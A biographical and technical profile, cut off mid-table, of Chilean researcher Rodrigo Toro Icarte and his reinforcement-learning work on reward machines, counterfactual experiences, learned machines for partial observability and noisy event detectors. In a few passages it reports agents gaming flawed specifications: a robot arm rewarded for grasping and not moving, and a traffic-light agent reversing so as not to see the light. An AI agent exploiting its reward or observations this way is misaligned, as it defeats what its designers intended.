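# Rodrigo Toro Icarte: from Chile to reward machines in Toronto and back to the Universidad Católica

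## What did Toro Icarte study in Chile, and whom did he work with in Toronto?

Rodrigo Toro Icarte is a Chilean computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. He is known for reward machines, small finite state machines that give a learning program the structure of its task. His doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto takes its title from them. He is now an assistant professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (PUC) in Santiago, where he also began his academic career.

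Toro Icarte writes on his Toronto web page that he took an undergraduate degree in computer engineering and a master's in computer science at PUC, where he also taught the undergraduate course "Introduction to Computer Programming". His master's was supervised jointly by Alvaro Soto, who works on machine learning and computer vision, and Jorge Baier, who works on planning and search, an older tradition in which a program reasons from an explicit description of the world to a sequence of actions. Chile's national research agency, in ANID's *Rodrigo Andrés Toro Icarte*, gives 2015 as the year of a PUC degree in computer science but doesn't specify which degree it means.

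### Commonsense facts for image search

Toro Icarte's earliest conference paper, *How a General-Purpose Commonsense Ontology can Improve Performance of Learning-Based Image Retrieval* (2017), combines his two supervisors' fields. He and his co-authors, Baier, Soto and Cristian Ruz, asked whether a database of everyday facts could help a vision system find the photograph that a sentence describes. All three co-authors were at PUC, but Toro Icarte had already moved to Toronto on a Chilean state scholarship when the paper came out.

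The database was ConceptNet, a large network of statements such as "a chef is located at the kitchen" or "a tuxedo is a jacket". The vision system was a set of detectors, one for each of the 1,000 most common words in a collection of captions. Each detector gives an image a score between 0 and 1 for its word, and multiplying the scores for the words in a sentence gives a reasonably good ranking of images. A word like "chef" has no detector and so drops out of the search, but ConceptNet links it to "person", "dish" and "kitchen", which do have detectors.

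For a missing word w, a related word w′ and an image I, the method starts from an identity of probability theory:

P(w | I) = P(w | w′, I) · P(w′ | I) + P(w | not w′, I) · P(not w′ | I)

The detector for w′ supplies P(w′ | I). The team estimated P(w | w′, I) using ESPGAME, a collection of images that people had tagged, by calculating what share of the images tagged w′ were also tagged w. They then combined the estimates from all the related words, and taking the largest worked best overall.

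On 9,903 queries that contained at least one such missing word, the share with the right image in the top ten rose from 45.7 to 48.2 percent. The median rank of the right image fell from 13 to 12 and the mean rank from 74.6 to 60.6. ESPGAME tags without ConceptNet lowered the mean rank only to 66.2, so ConceptNet did help. Over the full test set of 5,000 images the gain was smaller, from 51.0 to 51.9 percent in the top ten, and the median stayed at 10. The mean moved more than the median, which suggests that the extra knowledge mostly helped searches that had ranked the right image very low.

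When the team used ConceptNet alone and treated every link as certain, results were worse than with the tags alone, because many of the database's links are false or have nothing to do with how things look. In their conference slides, Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote, "CN for image retrieval... sucks!" Even the filtered version could make results worse. One query contained the word "resort", which both sources tie closely to "hotel", and the hotel detector then outweighed the rest of the sentence.

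### The Toronto group

In Toronto he joined the knowledge representation group, which studies how to write down what a program should know in a formal language it can reason with. Sheila McIlraith supervised him. He was also a member of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the city. The two universities were already linked through Baier, who was a Toronto alumnus, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T experts in AI explore a classical problem*, and had published with McIlraith on planning as early as 2006. ANID has two Toronto entries for Toro Icarte, one in computer science dated 2018 and one in artificial intelligence dated 2022. His thesis, *Reward Machines*, is also dated 2022 on dblp's bibliography page, *Rodrigo Toro Icarte*.

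As of April 2025, that page lists 18 conference and journal papers by him. McIlraith is a co-author of 15, Toryn Klassen of 10, Richard Valenzano of seven and Alberto Camacho of one. Klassen co-wrote all seven of the papers with Valenzano, so a team of four produced the core of the early work. They wrote three papers in 2018, two in 2019 with additional co-authors, and two long journal articles in 2022 and 2023. The list omits at least two papers that the engineering school of the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile credits to him, a 2024 article in *Applied Sciences* and a 2025 computer vision paper, neither of them with McIlraith.

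Klassen was a fellow doctoral student who did his PhD from 2015 to 2021 under McIlraith and the logician Hector Levesque, according to his university page, *Toryn Qwyllyn Klassen*. He has stayed on with McIlraith as a postdoctoral fellow in AI safety. His research includes how to keep an agent from causing side effects when its stated objective is incomplete.

Valenzano's background was in planning and search. He had a doctorate from the University of Alberta and had helped develop a planning program that twice won a track of the International Planning Competition, according to the Vector Institute's *Rick Valenzano*. He was a postdoctoral fellow in Toronto when the collaboration began. By 2018 he had moved to the company Element AI, where he worked for three years, partly on a product that helps large investors rebalance their portfolios. Toronto Metropolitan University, then called Ryerson,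 announced his arrival as an assistant professor in its *New Faculty Profile* (2021). He still holds that post.

Camacho did more related work than the single joint paper suggests. He too was McIlraith's doctoral student, from 2014 to 2022. His CV lists two papers with McIlraith and others from 2017, a year before the first paper on reward machines, on rewards written in temporal logic and on automata that guide an agent towards them. He went on to Google Brain and then to X, Alphabet's "moonshot" laboratory, where he was a senior research scientist in June 2023.

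The order of authors is a better clue to who had which idea than the number of shared papers, and Toro Icarte comes first on all three papers of 2018. When McIlraith (2021) presented the whole line of work in *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, her first acknowledgements slide listed only him, and the next added Camacho, Klassen and Valenzano.

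### A key, a door and some nails

In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues used a small maze that also helps explain the vocabulary of RL. The maze contains a key, a locked red door and nails on the floor, and the agent moves through it one square at a time. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for stepping on nails. It earns 1,000 points for reaching the door with the key, which ends the episode.

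This scoring rule is the reward function. A programmer usually writes it, but the agent sees only the resulting number after each step. The agent has to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. An agent that needs less experience to find a good policy has better sample efficiency. Here the large reward comes only at the end, so an agent that wanders at random may take thousands of steps before it learns that the door has any value.

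Standard RL algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state recorded only the agent's square, the same move at the door would earn either 1,000 or nothing, depending on whether the agent had already been to the key. Such a reward is non-Markovian because it depends on what happened earlier. A related problem is partial observability. An agent that sees only the room it is in may lack information that matters for its choice, such as whether there was a key in the room it just left.

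Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a way to write down such histories. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking programs. It adds "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to "and", "or" and "not". "Get the key and then go to the door" becomes "eventually (at the key, and next eventually (at the door))". McIlraith told the University of Toronto's news service that such statements sound a lot like English instructions but are unambiguous.

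### Advice that the agent may ignore

The maze paper uses LTL as a language for advice. It builds on R-MAX, an algorithm in which the agent learns a model of what each action does, assumes that every untried action gives the maximum reward, and so keeps heading for the nearest one. Toro Icarte and colleagues changed the order in which the agent tries these actions. Their program turns the advice into small automata that track how much of it the agent has followed. It then estimates distance by adding the horizontal and vertical steps, ignoring walls, and picks the untried action that seems closest to the next step of the advice. Actions that would break the advice get the lowest priority.

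They stay in the queue, though, so that the agent eventually tries everything within reach. The paper includes a proof sketch that, in a deterministic environment, the agent ends up with the best policy however bad the advice was. A hard constraint doesn't guarantee this, because it can rule out the best policy.

The team tested this on a 25 × 50 maze, with 20 runs for each piece of advice. Good advice gave the agent a decent policy early, and the agent recovered even from being told to visit every nail. Plain R-MAX started badly but reached the optimal policy sooner than an agent advised to "get the key and then go to the door", since an agent heading for the key puts off exploring what is nearby.

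On ten harder maps, each with four rooms full of nails and deadly holes, plain R-MAX never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice about keys and doors did not help, because the agent always fell into a hole first. Advice to avoid holes and nails gave better results, and combining the two kinds gave the best. These effects are large, but the agent was also given a sense of direction, and its actions never failed. In a talk that May, Toro Icarte and colleagues showed that good advice also sped up learning with a different base algorithm, in a maze where moves fail one time in five.

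### Several tasks at once

Advice does not change the reward function, but in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) used the formula to define it. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it completes the formula and 0 otherwise. Their motivating example is a household robot that has to do the laundry. Someone has to specify the task because, as they put it, "Your dirty socks are not going to reward the robot." A labelling function connects the words in the formula to what the agent perceives by reporting which events have just occurred.

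This kind of reward is non-Markovian, but a technique called progression solves the problem. After each step, the program removes the part of the formula that the agent has fulfilled. For example, if the task is "eventually b, and then eventually c", only "eventually c" remains once b has happened. An agent given its current state and the remaining formula needs no other memory of the past, so ordinary RL works again.

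Progression also breaks tasks into parts. "First b, then c" and "first d, then c" both shrink to "eventually c", so the agent has three things to learn, one of them shared. The team's algorithm, LPOPL, learns them all at once with Q-learning. For each formula it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, it corrects the estimate:

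Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the correction, γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Q′ is the estimate for the formula that remains after the step, so what is learned about "eventually c" also improves the estimates for the longer tasks. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn about one way of behaving from experience gathered while behaving in another, so a single walk through the world can improve the estimates for every task.

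The experiments used Minecraft-style grids and ten tasks, such as making a bed from wood and grass. They compared LPOPL with a deep Q-network that received the state and the remaining formula, and with two hierarchical methods, which learn a separate skill for each event and then a controller that puts the skills in sequence. A known weakness of the hierarchical methods is that a skill trained only to reach wood cannot take into account where the agent must go next. The quickest way to the wood may leave the agent far from the factory where it needs to use it.

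LPOPL reached the optimal policy on all ten tasks, while the better hierarchical method settled on a worse one. LPOPL also improved about as fast at the start, although it was learning 27 sets of estimates and the hierarchical method was learning only eight skills. The gap was widest on five maps that the team had chosen from 1,000 because short-sighted skills do badly on them. The five random maps are therefore the fairer test, and LPOPL did better on those too.

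The language also let the team vary the tasks in two ways. When they removed unnecessary ordering, so that the agent could fetch the grass or the wood first, the best achievable reward rose by 8 percent. When they required the agent to be in a shelter at night, the tasks became harder for all the methods, and LPOPL still did best.

LPOPL is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only when it stores its estimates in a table, and the experiments used neural networks instead. The number of subtasks can also grow exponentially with the length of a formula, although the team did not see this in practice. They left open whether LPOPL would keep its lead in more complex environments.

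That summer, the same four authors also published *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), which kept the off-policy learning but replaced the formula with a finite state machine.

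## What is a reward machine, and how does it help an agent learn faster?

An RL agent normally treats its reward function as a black box and has to work out the task from the numbers it receives. The agent reasonably starts without a model of its surroundings, because the programmer often doesn't have one either. But someone has to program the reward, even for a physical robot, because no agent perceives reward in the world. In their 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues argued that there is therefore little reason to hide that program from the agent.

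The first half of Toro Icarte's thesis develops the idea that a programmer can write the reward as a small machine, and the agent can use the machine's structure to learn from less experience. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022, gives the fullest account.

### A machine for delivering coffee

The running example is a workplace laid out as a grid. It has two coffee stations, a mail room, an office, and decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The agent has to bring coffee to the office without breaking anything.

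A reward machine for such a task is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the task.
- δᵤ gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the events that have just occurred.
- δᵣ gives the reward. In a "simple" machine this is a number that depends on the machine state and the events. In the general form, each machine state has its own reward function, which can also take account of the agent's exact state and action.

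As in the LTL work, a labelling function reports the events after each step, such as "at the coffee station" or "at the office". The coffee machine has two ordinary states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Reaches coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Anything else | No coffee yet | 0 |
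| Has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

The agent earns 1 for stepping into the office if it has already fetched coffee and 0 if it hasn't, so the reward is non-Markovian if the agent knows only its own square. The machine state records whether the agent has fetched the coffee. Once the agent tracks the pair (s, u), where s is the environment state and u the machine state, the reward and the next pair depend only on the current pair and the action, so any standard RL algorithm can learn the task.

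### Learning several things from one step

The agent can use the same Q-learning update as LPOPL, the team's earlier algorithm for LTL tasks, with the machine state u in place of the remaining formula. After each step, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, u, a) a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus γ times its best estimate for the next pair of environment and machine states. If the step ends the task, the target is the reward alone.

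This version is the baseline in the experiments. It makes the task learnable, but it updates value estimates only for the machine state the agent is in. The 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), updates them for every machine state. Since the agent has the machine, it can calculate what reward the same step would have earned from any other machine state, and which state the machine would have moved to next.

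The agent can start learning the way to the office before it has ever found coffee. Suppose that all estimates start at 0, that α is 0.5, and that the agent wanders into the office without coffee. For "no coffee yet", the reward is 0 and the estimates for the next step are also 0, so the estimate stays at 0. For "has coffee", the same step would have earned 1 and ended the task, so the estimate rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. If the agent later steps onto the square from which it entered the office, and γ is 0.9, the "has coffee" estimate for that step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

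Q-learning can learn from these imagined experiences because it is off-policy. They are accurate because the machine state doesn't affect how the agent moves. If carrying a cup slowed the agent down, the cup would have to be part of the environment state, and walking without it would teach the agent less about walking with it.

The JAIR article recasts the idea as counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step, the program generates one experience per machine state and passes them all to an ordinary off-policy algorithm. This adds two lines of code to Q-learning. When the estimates are stored in a table, CRM and QRM behave identically. With neural networks, QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. CRM is much easier to combine with existing algorithms, although it needed a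 larger network to match QRM in the team's only comparison.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The standard proof for Q-learning still applies because each imagined experience has the same probability as a real one would have had. The result guarantees convergence in the limit but does not establish how much faster CRM converges, and it does not extend to neural networks.

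CRM resembles hindsight experience replay, a 2017 technique that learns from a failed attempt by treating the place the agent reached as its goal. Reward machines can describe tasks that this technique can't, such as running laps or reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. But hindsight replay can produce a policy that works for goals that weren't in its training, and the team did not know how to do the same for new reward machines.

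### Why the hierarchical method can take a worse route

The JAIR article also describes a hierarchical method, HRM. The agent learns a separate skill, called an option, for each transition between two machine states, and a higher-level policy chooses which option to use next. If the task is to deliver coffee and mail, one option fetches the coffee first and another fetches the mail first, and the higher-level policy can choose whichever item is closer. An option gets a bonus as soon as it causes its transition, so the agent receives useful feedback long before finishing the whole task.

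HRM is short-sighted in the same way as the hierarchical methods in the LTL experiments. In the office, the option for fetching coffee goes to the nearest station, even though the whole route is shorter through the other one. More training doesn't fix this, because the option already takes the shortest path to coffee. CRM avoids the problem because its estimates for "no coffee yet" include the value of what comes after the coffee.

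### Shaping the reward

*LTL and Beyond*, a 2019 paper by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, added a third method, which uses the machine to generate intermediate rewards automatically. The method relies on a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. If each state has a number Φ, called its potential, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for every step does not change which policies are optimal.

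To find the potentials, the program calculates the value of each machine state as if the machine were the whole world and the agent could trigger any event at will. With γ = 0.9, the values are 0.9 for "no coffee yet", 1 for "has coffee" and 0 for the end. Each state's potential is the negative of its value. An uneventful step then earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 before the agent has coffee and 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 afterwards. Picking up the coffee adds nothing, and delivering it adds 1 to the ordinary reward of 1.

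The minus sign looks odd because it makes the potential fall as the agent makes progress. It is meant to give the agent slightly more reward per step with coffee than without it, and so a reason to fetch some. More strangely, breaking a decoration now earns 0.9 before the agent has coffee and 1 after, because the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential. This does no harm in the long run, since the shaping adds a discounted total of 0.9 to every possible course of action from the start. An agent that wanders forever without coffee, for example, collects 0.09 per step, which also comes to 0.9 after discounting. Only the real reward for delivery therefore separates a good policy from a bad one.

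The method works only for simple reward machines. It sped up QRM in two grid worlds but not in an environment with continuous movement. In the later JAIR experiments, it helped Q-learning and CRM in grid worlds, usually made HRM worse for reasons the team could not explain, and didn't help in continuous environments.

### What the experiments found

The 2018 paper tested QRM on four office tasks, ten tasks in a Minecraft-style grid, and ten in "water world", a box of bouncing coloured balls that the agent must touch in a given order. One baseline was Q-learning with the machine state included. The other two were hierarchical methods with one skill per event, and one of these also used the reward machine to rule out pointless skills.

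QRM quickly reached the optimal policy on the office tasks. The hierarchical methods settled on worse policies, and plain Q-learning did not find an optimal policy in the 50,000 steps allowed. QRM also did best in the Minecraft grid. In water world, where it used neural networks and had no guarantee, it still clearly beat all three baselines.

The graphs in that paper make the hierarchical methods look worse than they were, because the team measured discounted reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues later gave the example of a policy that takes 104 steps when the best policy takes 100. It scores only 0.66 when γ is 0.9, and 0.41 when γ is 0.8. The JAIR article switched to average reward per step, on which the same policy scores 0.96. It also added single-task experiments, because some readers had concluded that QRM worked only when an agent was learning several tasks at once.

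The new experiments included Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. Each baseline was the underlying algorithm with the reward machine's state added to its input.

| Environment | Underlying algorithm | Best final policy | Average running time: baseline / CRM / HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | Q-learning | CRM | 2.9 / 32.1 / 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-style grid, ten tasks | Q-learning | CRM | 1.3 / 49.2 / 62.4 minutes |
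| Water world, ten tasks | Double DQN | CRM | 3.1 / 23.4 / 37.1 hours |
| Half-Cheetah, running laps | DDPG | CRM | 7.7 / 6.4 / 5.2 hours |
| Half-Cheetah, reaching a distant point | DDPG | HRM | 7.1 / 7.4 / 5.7 hours |

Both methods beat the baseline in every experiment. HRM usually learned faster at first, and CRM then overtook it. With only one office task to learn, CRM still beat the baseline, but by a smaller margin.

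The robot had 1,000 time steps to run back and forth between two points. By the end of training, it averaged nine laps with CRM and about six with HRM. With CRM it learned to brake before each turning point, while with HRM it arrived at full speed and overshot. The baseline did no better than random, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

The team designed the last task to favour HRM. The robot had to pass four markers and reach a fifth, and it was rewarded only at the end, apart from a small penalty for using force. CRM's method of imagining different machine states doesn't help much in this task, because a robot that reaches the fifth marker has already passed the other four. HRM gave a bonus at each marker, and its robot arrived in under 90 steps. With CRM, the robot arrived in 120 steps in some runs, but the results were unreliable.

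CRM learns faster in the sense that it needs fewer steps in the environment, but the computation can take much longer. After each step, it makes one update per machine state, and in the multitask experiments it does so for the machines of all the tasks. The extra computation is worthwhile when each step involves a real robot or a slow simulator. Saving steps matters less in a small grid world, although on the harder tasks the baseline might never find the reward.

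### Other languages for the same machine

Depending on the task, it can be easier to write a description in LTL, regular expressions or a programming language than to draw a state machine. Writing a new learning algorithm for each language would be a lot of work, so Camacho and colleagues proposed using a program to translate them all into a common format, reward machines.

The user supplies a list of pairs, each with a reward and a formula that specifies when to give it. The program turns each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the histories that satisfy the formula. It then runs the automata side by side as one reward machine, which gives the sum of the rewards for all automata in an accepting state. The paper proves that this machine gives the same rewards as the original list. The method covers several variants of LTL, regular expressions,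 and parts of both Golog, a language for programming agents, and TLA+, a language for checking concurrent systems.

In the worst case, translating a formula from one of the LTL variants can produce an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, and combining automata multiplies their numbers of states. Existing tools work well in practice, according to the paper. Formulas can also be easy to get wrong. The one for the coffee task needs an extra clause to stop the agent from collecting a second reward by visiting the office again.

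### Tasks that need counting

Like reward machines, all these languages can only tell histories apart if a regular expression can. A finite machine with enough states can count to ten, but it can't count without a bound, so it can't express "visit A as often as necessary, then visit C the same number of times".

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) addressed part of this problem by adding a stack, a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the top item. Klassen and McIlraith are among the authors, but Toro Icarte is not. In one experiment, the agent had to find treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same path. The machine stored each move on the stack and removed the moves one by one on the way back. An agent that saw only the top item learned the task in all three mazes, up to 20 × 20 squares. One that saw the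 whole stack learned it only in the 5 × 5 maze, because it had far more situations to learn about. Machines with two or more counters can express tasks that a single stack can't, but the number of situations the agent must learn about can grow very quickly.

### Who writes the machine?

The other limit is that someone has to write the reward machine and the labelling function. Two later projects by other researchers use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, for much of this work.

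In *ARM-FM* (2025), Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues had GPT-4o write the reward machine, the code that detects events, and a short description of each machine state. Agents trained with these machines solved three long grid-world tasks on which all the baselines failed, and learned to mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like 3D world. The policy also received a numerical encoding of the current machine state's description. This let an agent trained on two tasks solve a new one made up of familiar parts, which partly provides the generalisation that CRM lacked.

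People still had to correct some of the machines. One machine did not allow for the agent dropping a key, another gave too few intermediate rewards, and in the robot-arm tasks the reward values encouraged the arm to grasp an object and then not move it. The last case is an example of a wider problem Toro Icarte and colleagues had acknowledged. A reward machine makes a task easier to specify, but the specification may still not match what the designer wanted.

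In ARM-FM, the event detectors are code with access to the environment's internal state, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) instead detects events with a model that interprets images. The same model, Gemma-4-31B, also wrote reward machines from English task descriptions, and 114 of 120 matched the reference machine exactly. Agents guided by the image labels did better on all 12 tasks than agents trained with three methods that use no reward machine. Their success rates ranged from 53 percent, on a task that involved closing and locking a drawer and a window, to 100 percent on two grid-world tasks. However, these agents used reward machines written by experts, so the success rates measure the image labelling and not the whole process from an English description to a trained agent.

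## Can an agent learn its own reward machine, and what if it misreads events?

In the second half of his thesis, Toro Icarte no longer assumed that the agent is given a reward machine. The agent builds one from its own experience and uses it as a memory in tasks where its current view is not enough to choose well. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* at NeurIPS in 2019. An extended version, *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), improved the search for a reward machine and appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

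### A cookie in one of two rooms

The running example has three rooms joined by a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in either the green room or the blue one. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, the old cookie disappears and a new one appears at random in one of the two rooms.

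The hallway is what makes this hard. It looks the same whether or not there is a cookie, but the right move depends on what happened earlier. A reward machine with four states records everything the agent needs:

- There is no cookie.
- There is a cookie in the green room or the blue room.
- There is a cookie in the green room.
- There is a cookie in the blue room.

Pressing the button moves the machine from "no cookie" to "green or blue". If the agent then finds the blue room empty, the machine moves to "green". Eating the cookie returns the machine to its starting state.

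None of this is necessary to get the rewards right, since a machine with a single state that gives a reward of 1 for every cookie eaten produces exactly the same rewards. But that machine is useless as a memory, so the usual way of learning automata, which looks for the smallest one that reproduces the observed outputs, would find the wrong machine. Another option was to look for the machine whose best policy collects the most reward. Three states are enough for that here (press the button, try the blue room, then try the green room), but the team would have had to solve the whole learning problem for every candidate machine.

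They looked instead for a machine that helps to predict what the agent will observe next. They call a machine perfect if

P(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = P(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

where o stands for observations, a for actions, r for rewards and u for the machine state. In other words, once the machine state is known, the rest of the history adds nothing to the prediction. The team proved that the best policy based on the current observation and the state of a perfect machine is also the best policy for the original task.

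### Searching for the machine

Predicting raw observations can be very expensive, especially if they are images. The team settled for a weaker requirement, that the machine should predict which high-level events are possible next. The method has four steps:

1. The agent acts at random, for 200,000 steps in the experiments, and the labelling function turns its experience into sequences of events, called traces.
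2. A search program looks for the machine that best predicts these traces.
3. The agent learns a policy that takes both the current observation and the machine state into account.
4. If an event occurs that the machine had ruled out, the program adds the new trace to its data and searches again. It adopts a new machine only if that machine has a lower cost, and the agent then learns its policy again from scratch.

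The search minimises the cost

Σᵢ Σₜ log |N(uᵢₜ, σᵢₜ)|

Here σᵢₜ is the set of events at step t of trace i, and uᵢₜ is the machine state at that step. N(u, σ) contains every event set that came right after σ in the data while the machine was in state u. The cost is therefore low when the machine state leaves few possibilities for the next event set.

Suppose the agent is about to leave the hallway. With the one-state machine, it might next see the orange room, or the green or blue room with or without a cookie. These five possibilities give a penalty of log 5, about 1.61. If the four-state machine is in its "blue" state, only three possibilities remain: the orange room, the blue room with a cookie and the green room without one. The penalty falls to log 3, about 1.10.

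The constraints limit the number of machine states (to ten in the learning experiments) and allow only one next state for each combination of state and events. Every trace has to start in the initial state and follow the machine's transitions. N must include everything that came next in the traces, so the program can't lower the objective by ignoring observations. The program doesn't use rewards in the search, but fills them in afterwards from the averages in the traces.

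To save time, the program can collapse repeated events, so that seven steps in the hallway count as one. This shrank a million steps of experience to fewer than 50,000, but it assumes that how long something lasts doesn't matter.

The 2019 paper used tabu search, which starts with a random machine, evaluates every machine that differs from it by one transition, and moves to the best one that isn't on a list of recent choices. For the journal version, the team compared this with two exact methods and a local search that restarts from a new random machine whenever it gets stuck. They gave each method ten minutes on each of 120 problems. Counting ties, the restarting search found the best machine on 85 of them, constraint programming on 60, mixed integer linear programming on 38 and tabu search on 28. The exact methods ran on commercial solvers and did well with little data, but the restarting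 search, a simple Python program, beat them on the larger data sets.

### Sharing experience when part of the world is hidden

The agent can still use QRM, the algorithm that updates the estimates for every machine state after each step, but the imagined experiences are no longer always accurate. In the coffee task, the machine state had no effect on how the world behaved, whereas here it stands for hidden facts about the world. If the agent walks into the green room and sees a cookie, that outcome is impossible in the state "blue", and using it to update the estimates for "blue" would distort them. The modified QRM therefore uses a step to update only the machine states in which the traces show that the outcome can happen. This removes some of the errors but not all, because an outcome can be possible in two states but much more likely in one.

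### Three tasks and four baselines

The experiments used the cookie task and two others with the same layout of rooms and hallway. In all three, moves failed 5 percent of the time. In the symbol task, a sign in the orange room shows which symbol to go to, and sometimes in which room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right symbol and −1 for a wrong one. In the two-keys task, the agent has to open two doors to reach a coffee. Each door needs its own key, the agent can carry only one key at a time, and the keys start in random places.

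Three of the baselines were the standard deep RL algorithms A3C, PPO and ACER, each with an LSTM, a neural network that carries a summary of the past from step to step. The fourth was a double DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, which took the last ten observations as input. All four also received the output of the event detectors.

The baselines did better than chance but made little progress on any task. With the restarting search, agents that learned a reward machine reached an optimal policy in the cookie task and came close in the symbol task. In the two-keys task, the modified QRM ended with a considerably better policy than a double DQN with the same kind of learned machine. The graphs show the median of 30 runs for the new method but the best result at each point for the baselines, which if anything favours the baselines. However, the team designed all three tasks around the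 need to remember a few discrete facts, which reward machines do well.

Two researchers from outside the original team of four, Ethan Waldie and Margarita Castro, also worked on this. An earlier conference version, *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019), lists Waldie, from Toronto's computer science department, as second author and Castro as a member of the university's department of mechanical and industrial engineering. By the time of the extended version, Castro and Toro Icarte were both at PUC. PUC's record of the published article, *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2023), lists Castro as fourth author and Waldie as fifth.

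### Where the method falls short

Toro Icarte and colleagues gave an example in which their search can fail. A hidden force pulls the agent down, so it usually moves down when it tries to move up, and a button switches the force off. The agent should press the button and then go up to a cookie. A perfect machine needs only two states, "force on" and "force off". But the button changes how likely each outcome is without changing which events are possible, so the search does not rank this machine above one that ignores the button.

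One reviewer's main concern, in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), was whether the search would scale. The final paper reports that the search took less than two and a half minutes on a million steps of experience, using 62 parallel workers. But the program has to evaluate every neighbouring machine, and their number grows with the number of event types. The team also did not know how to keep what the agent had learned when the machine changed. Someone still had to supply a good set of event detectors, and it was unclear what to do if the detectors made mistakes.

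### Letting the agent write its own notes

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues tried a more lightweight kind of memory in *The act of remembering* (2020), one that needs neither event detectors nor a separate search. At each step, the agent sees its surroundings and the contents of an external memory, then chooses an action in the world and an action that changes the memory.

The idea dates from the 1990s, when researchers gave agents a few bits of memory to write to, but it worked poorly beyond small problems. The number of possible writing actions doubles with every bit. The agent can also write things that aren't true. In the task with the hidden force, it might record that the force is off before it has touched the button, and then expect to reach the cookie easily. Toro Icarte and colleagues replaced the bits with a short list of past observations. The agent decides only whether to add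 the current one, so it can't record something it never saw.

With a memory that held six observations, PPO solved hallway tasks on which PPO with an LSTM did no better than chance. On ordinary processors, training was 1.06 to 9.85 times faster than with an LSTM. The new memory also worked well in the task with the hidden force. But learning can settle on a poor policy even when the memory is large enough for the best one, and the team proved that no general guarantee is possible for the version with bits.

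### When the detectors are wrong

A robot's camera may mistake one object for another or miss an event entirely. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), by Li, Chen and colleagues including Toro Icarte, Klassen and McIlraith, addresses this problem for agents that already have a correct reward machine but can't be sure which state it is in. The agent receives the true rewards during training but not afterwards.

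Their simplest example is a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Some squares contain only iron pyrite, which the robot can't reliably tell from gold. The team compared three ways of tracking the machine state:

- The naive method accepts the detector's best guess. If a square of pyrite looks 60 percent likely to be gold, the robot digs there once, treats the gold as collected and leaves.
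- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every reading as new evidence. If the robot digs in a square that has a 30 percent chance of gold, the probability that it has gold becomes 0.3. After a second dig in the same square it rises to 0.51, and after k digs to 1 − 0.7ᵏ. In reality it should stay at 0.3, since the square either contains gold or doesn't.
- Temporal dependency modelling predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, usually with a neural network trained for that purpose. It can learn that repeated readings of the same thing are not independent.

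The second method failed badly in one of the other three test environments, although it seems like an obvious fix for the first. In the kitchen task, the agent must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each has a one in three chance of being done already, and the agent can't tell until it enters the kitchen. With independent updating, the estimated probability that a given chore is done rises to about 98 percent after ten steps outside the kitchen. The naive method succeeds here partly by luck, because anything less than 50 percent likely counts as false, so the agent goes in to clean.

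In the traffic light task, an agent with only a forward-facing camera has to fetch a package and bring it home. It can avoid seeing the light by reversing through the junction. In the colour matching task, a simulated robot car has to touch a pillar of the colour named in an instruction and then enter a portal. The agents learned to behave as follows:

| Task | Naive | Independent belief updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
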